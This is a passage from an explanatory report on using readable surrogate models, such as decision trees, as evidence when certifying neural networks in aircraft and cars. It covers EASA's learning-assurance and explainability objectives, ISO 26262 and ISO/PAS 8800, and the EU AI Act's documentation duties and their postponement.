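where G is the increase in the error rate, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

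With a million examples, a δ of 5% and a d of 10,000 (low for a neural network), the error rate could rise by up to 23 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would require about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

A surrogate could give a tighter bound. The braking tree with 32 fixed speed intervals has one adjustable threshold in each, so its d is only 32 and the bound falls to 1.9 points. Bazinet and colleagues' inequality adds the rate at which the tree and the network disagree, which is 0.78% on evenly spread inputs, so the network's error rate would be at most 2.7 points above the tree's error rate on the training examples. EASA mentions compressing a model as a way to get stronger bounds.

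The tree has this advantage only when labelled test data is scarce. EASA also accepts bounds from a large separate test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. With a million labelled test examples, a standard bound would put the network's true error rate at most about 0.12 percentage points above the measured one, so the developer would not need a tree.

### Explanations for engineers and authorities

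Pilots need short explanations during a flight, while engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need more detail. EASA calls the more detailed kind development explainability and sets three main objectives for it. Developers must list the people who need explanations (EXP-01), describe what those people need the explanations for (EXP-02), and document the methods that will provide them (EXP-03).

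The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help to find remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. A reviewer who traces each leaf of a surrogate back to a requirement works towards the same goals. But as with the second braking network, she will miss unintended behaviour that the surrogate does not reproduce.

For image networks, EASA's examples of ways to explain a whole component are pictures of the network's filters and generated or real images that strongly activate part of the network. For single outputs, its examples are saliency maps, pictures of activations and "local approximation", which includes LIME. EASA describes the list as illustrative, so a developer could still propose a global surrogate, but would have to justify it without help from the guidance.

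EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explanations, which it considers impractical without confidence in the network's performance. A surrogate could therefore add to the evidence from data and testing but not replace it.

### Doubts about faithful and readable surrogates

EASA took its list of methods from a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The project ended in 2021, and its example was a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. In the project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) doubt that a simple approximation of a complex model can be both faithful and transparent. They expect this to be easier if the approximation only has to be faithful near one input, as with LIME, or in one region.

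This doubt is a judgement about complex models, not a proven result about all networks. A one-line formula describes the braking network perfectly. But the doubt fits the evidence on camera networks, for which nobody seems to have produced a small global surrogate faithful enough for a safety trace.

Cima and colleagues are not much more hopeful about the methods that EASA lists for whole components. They regard pictures of filters and generated images as useful sanity checks that may reveal a fault but can't show that a network behaves correctly. A reviewer who could see every filter still might not understand how the filters interact.

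They propose using learning assurance itself as the system-level explanation. It combines the training data, the mathematical arguments for generalisation and a "W-shaped" development process, which adds data and training steps to the usual V-shaped sequence of design and testing. A pilot could examine the data, and a machine-learning specialist could check the statistical argument. In their view, this gives a stronger overall explanation than anyone can offer for complex human decisions.

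That stretches the meaning of "explanation". Learning assurance can explain why the network should detect most aircraft, but it can't explain why the network missed a particular one or show whether it relies on the horizon to find them. Like the version histories that Aravantinos and Diehl proposed, it documents what the engineers did but doesn't reveal the rules the network uses.

Cima and colleagues also exclude models that are readable by design, because they assume simpler models could not perform well enough in the applications they consider. Rudin would want developers to test that assumption. EASA's concept paper, by contrast, lets developers choose a simpler model that fits the data less closely, provided it meets the performance requirements, and lists ease of explanation as one reason to do so.

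### Where a surrogate could support EASA's objectives

Several objectives leave the choice of method to the developer. The last column of this table lists suggested uses for a surrogate, none of which EASA proposes.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Possible use of a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Bounds on generalisation | Combine a bound for a simple model with its measured disagreement |
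| LM-10 | Tests of the trained model against its requirements | Choose test inputs in every leaf, or prove agreement leaf by leaf |
| LM-13 | Tests in adverse conditions, including unusual cases | Use disagreements to find inputs worth testing |
| EXP-03 | Documented methods of explanation | Give reviewers a global or local surrogate, with its fidelity |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of outputs during operation | Run the surrogate beside the network as a check |

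EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. The leaf-by-leaf proofs for small networks with few inputs go further, because together they can cover the whole input range.

The concept paper also contains a precedent for using one model as evidence about another. A developer who has trained a model on unlabelled data may label the data, train a supervised model that mirrors the first, and use the supervised model to help meet some of the objectives. The supervised model doesn't have to be readable, and this option is available only at level D, the only level at which EASA allows unsupervised learning.

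After training a network, developers convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware. They must also set tolerances for how far the installed version's outputs may differ from the original's. A surrogate needs a similar claim of agreement with its network within a margin, although the installed and original versions should be nearly identical.

In aviation, a surrogate is a model that imitates a simulation. EASA sets two extra objectives for these surrogates. Developers must record how accurate the simulation is, and they must identify and reduce the uncertainty that the imitation adds. The same objectives would make sense for a readable surrogate, with the network in place of the simulation. EASA describes a learned model of a physical simulation as "another step away from reality", and a tree fitted to that model would be a further step away.

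The program that extracts a surrogate may need approval too. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out when an AI-based tool needs qualification, which means formally showing that users can rely on it. A tool needs qualification if people rely on its output for safety without full, independent verification, but may not need it if somebody does that verification. By that logic, an engineer who trusts an extracted tree without checking its fidelity would need a qualified extraction program. If she proves every leaf with a verifier, she depends much less on the extraction program but now depends on the verifier, and some verifiers have returned false proofs.

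### From guidance to binding rules in aviation

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

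Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that the second proposal was still to come. EASA's public summaries of the first proposal do not mention surrogates.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. Issue 2 rules out lowering the assurance level of anything inside a learned component. According to mefby, the new draft would allow lowering it by one level if the AI makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Neural networks might then become eligible for some functions even if they are no easier to understand.

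In its September paper, EASA still warns that developers may not be able to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by refining requirements step by step. It asks for explanations suited to the safety and operational context but does not prescribe their form.

### Cars

ISO 26262 is stricter about which traces must exist than about how engineers create them. Each safety requirement must be traceable to its source, to the more detailed requirements or the design that implements it, and to its verification. The second edition, from 2018, has no special rules for machine learning and does not mention surrogates. A surrogate could in principle support the link from a requirement to the design, but engineers would still need to support the claim that the surrogate agrees with the network.

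The car industry's levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the opposite direction from aviation's. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at level D. For software, it recommends development and testing methods for each level instead of setting a failure rate. It therefore gives no limit on how often a surrogate may disagree with a network at level D, so an engineer has to derive one from the hazard analysis.

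ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Its published scope includes safety requirements for AI functions, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures to control failures, testing, and evidence for a safety argument. This is similar to what aviation accepts. The scope does not mention readable surrogates, but a developer could present one as supporting evidence in the safety argument or use it as a runtime check, as one of the architectural measures.

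Another standard, ISO 22440, is still a draft and covers functional safety and AI in general. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, highlights the draft's appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may be relevant to programs that extract surrogates.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues at the University of York examined what explanations add to a safety case, using the example of a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off a ventilator. They showed where evidence from explanation methods could fit into the system's safety argument, and concluded that such methods are valuable but not enough to assure safety by themselves.

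### The EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, Article 11 of the AI Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation, including the system's general logic, main design choices, data and test results. Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. Neither article requires or mentions surrogates. A surrogate could help a provider describe the system's logic, or help users interpret an output, if the provider also reported where the surrogate differs from the network.

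These duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. When the EU writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this part of the Act.

The EU has postponed the duties for other high-risk systems. The Council gave final approval to the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

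The amendment also took machinery out of the directly applicable rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. In this example, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

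A local surrogate might help investigate such an accident, but investigators would first need the image the network received. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers of aviation systems to provide for such recordings, including enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs before an accident.

### Has any approved product relied on one?

There appears to be no public record of an approved car or aircraft system whose safety case relied on a readable surrogate of a neural network. The proposed ACAS Xu hybrid comes close, but its readable part is a lookup table that predates the networks. Manufacturers rarely publish complete safety cases, so a surrogate may have supported an approval without outsiders knowing.
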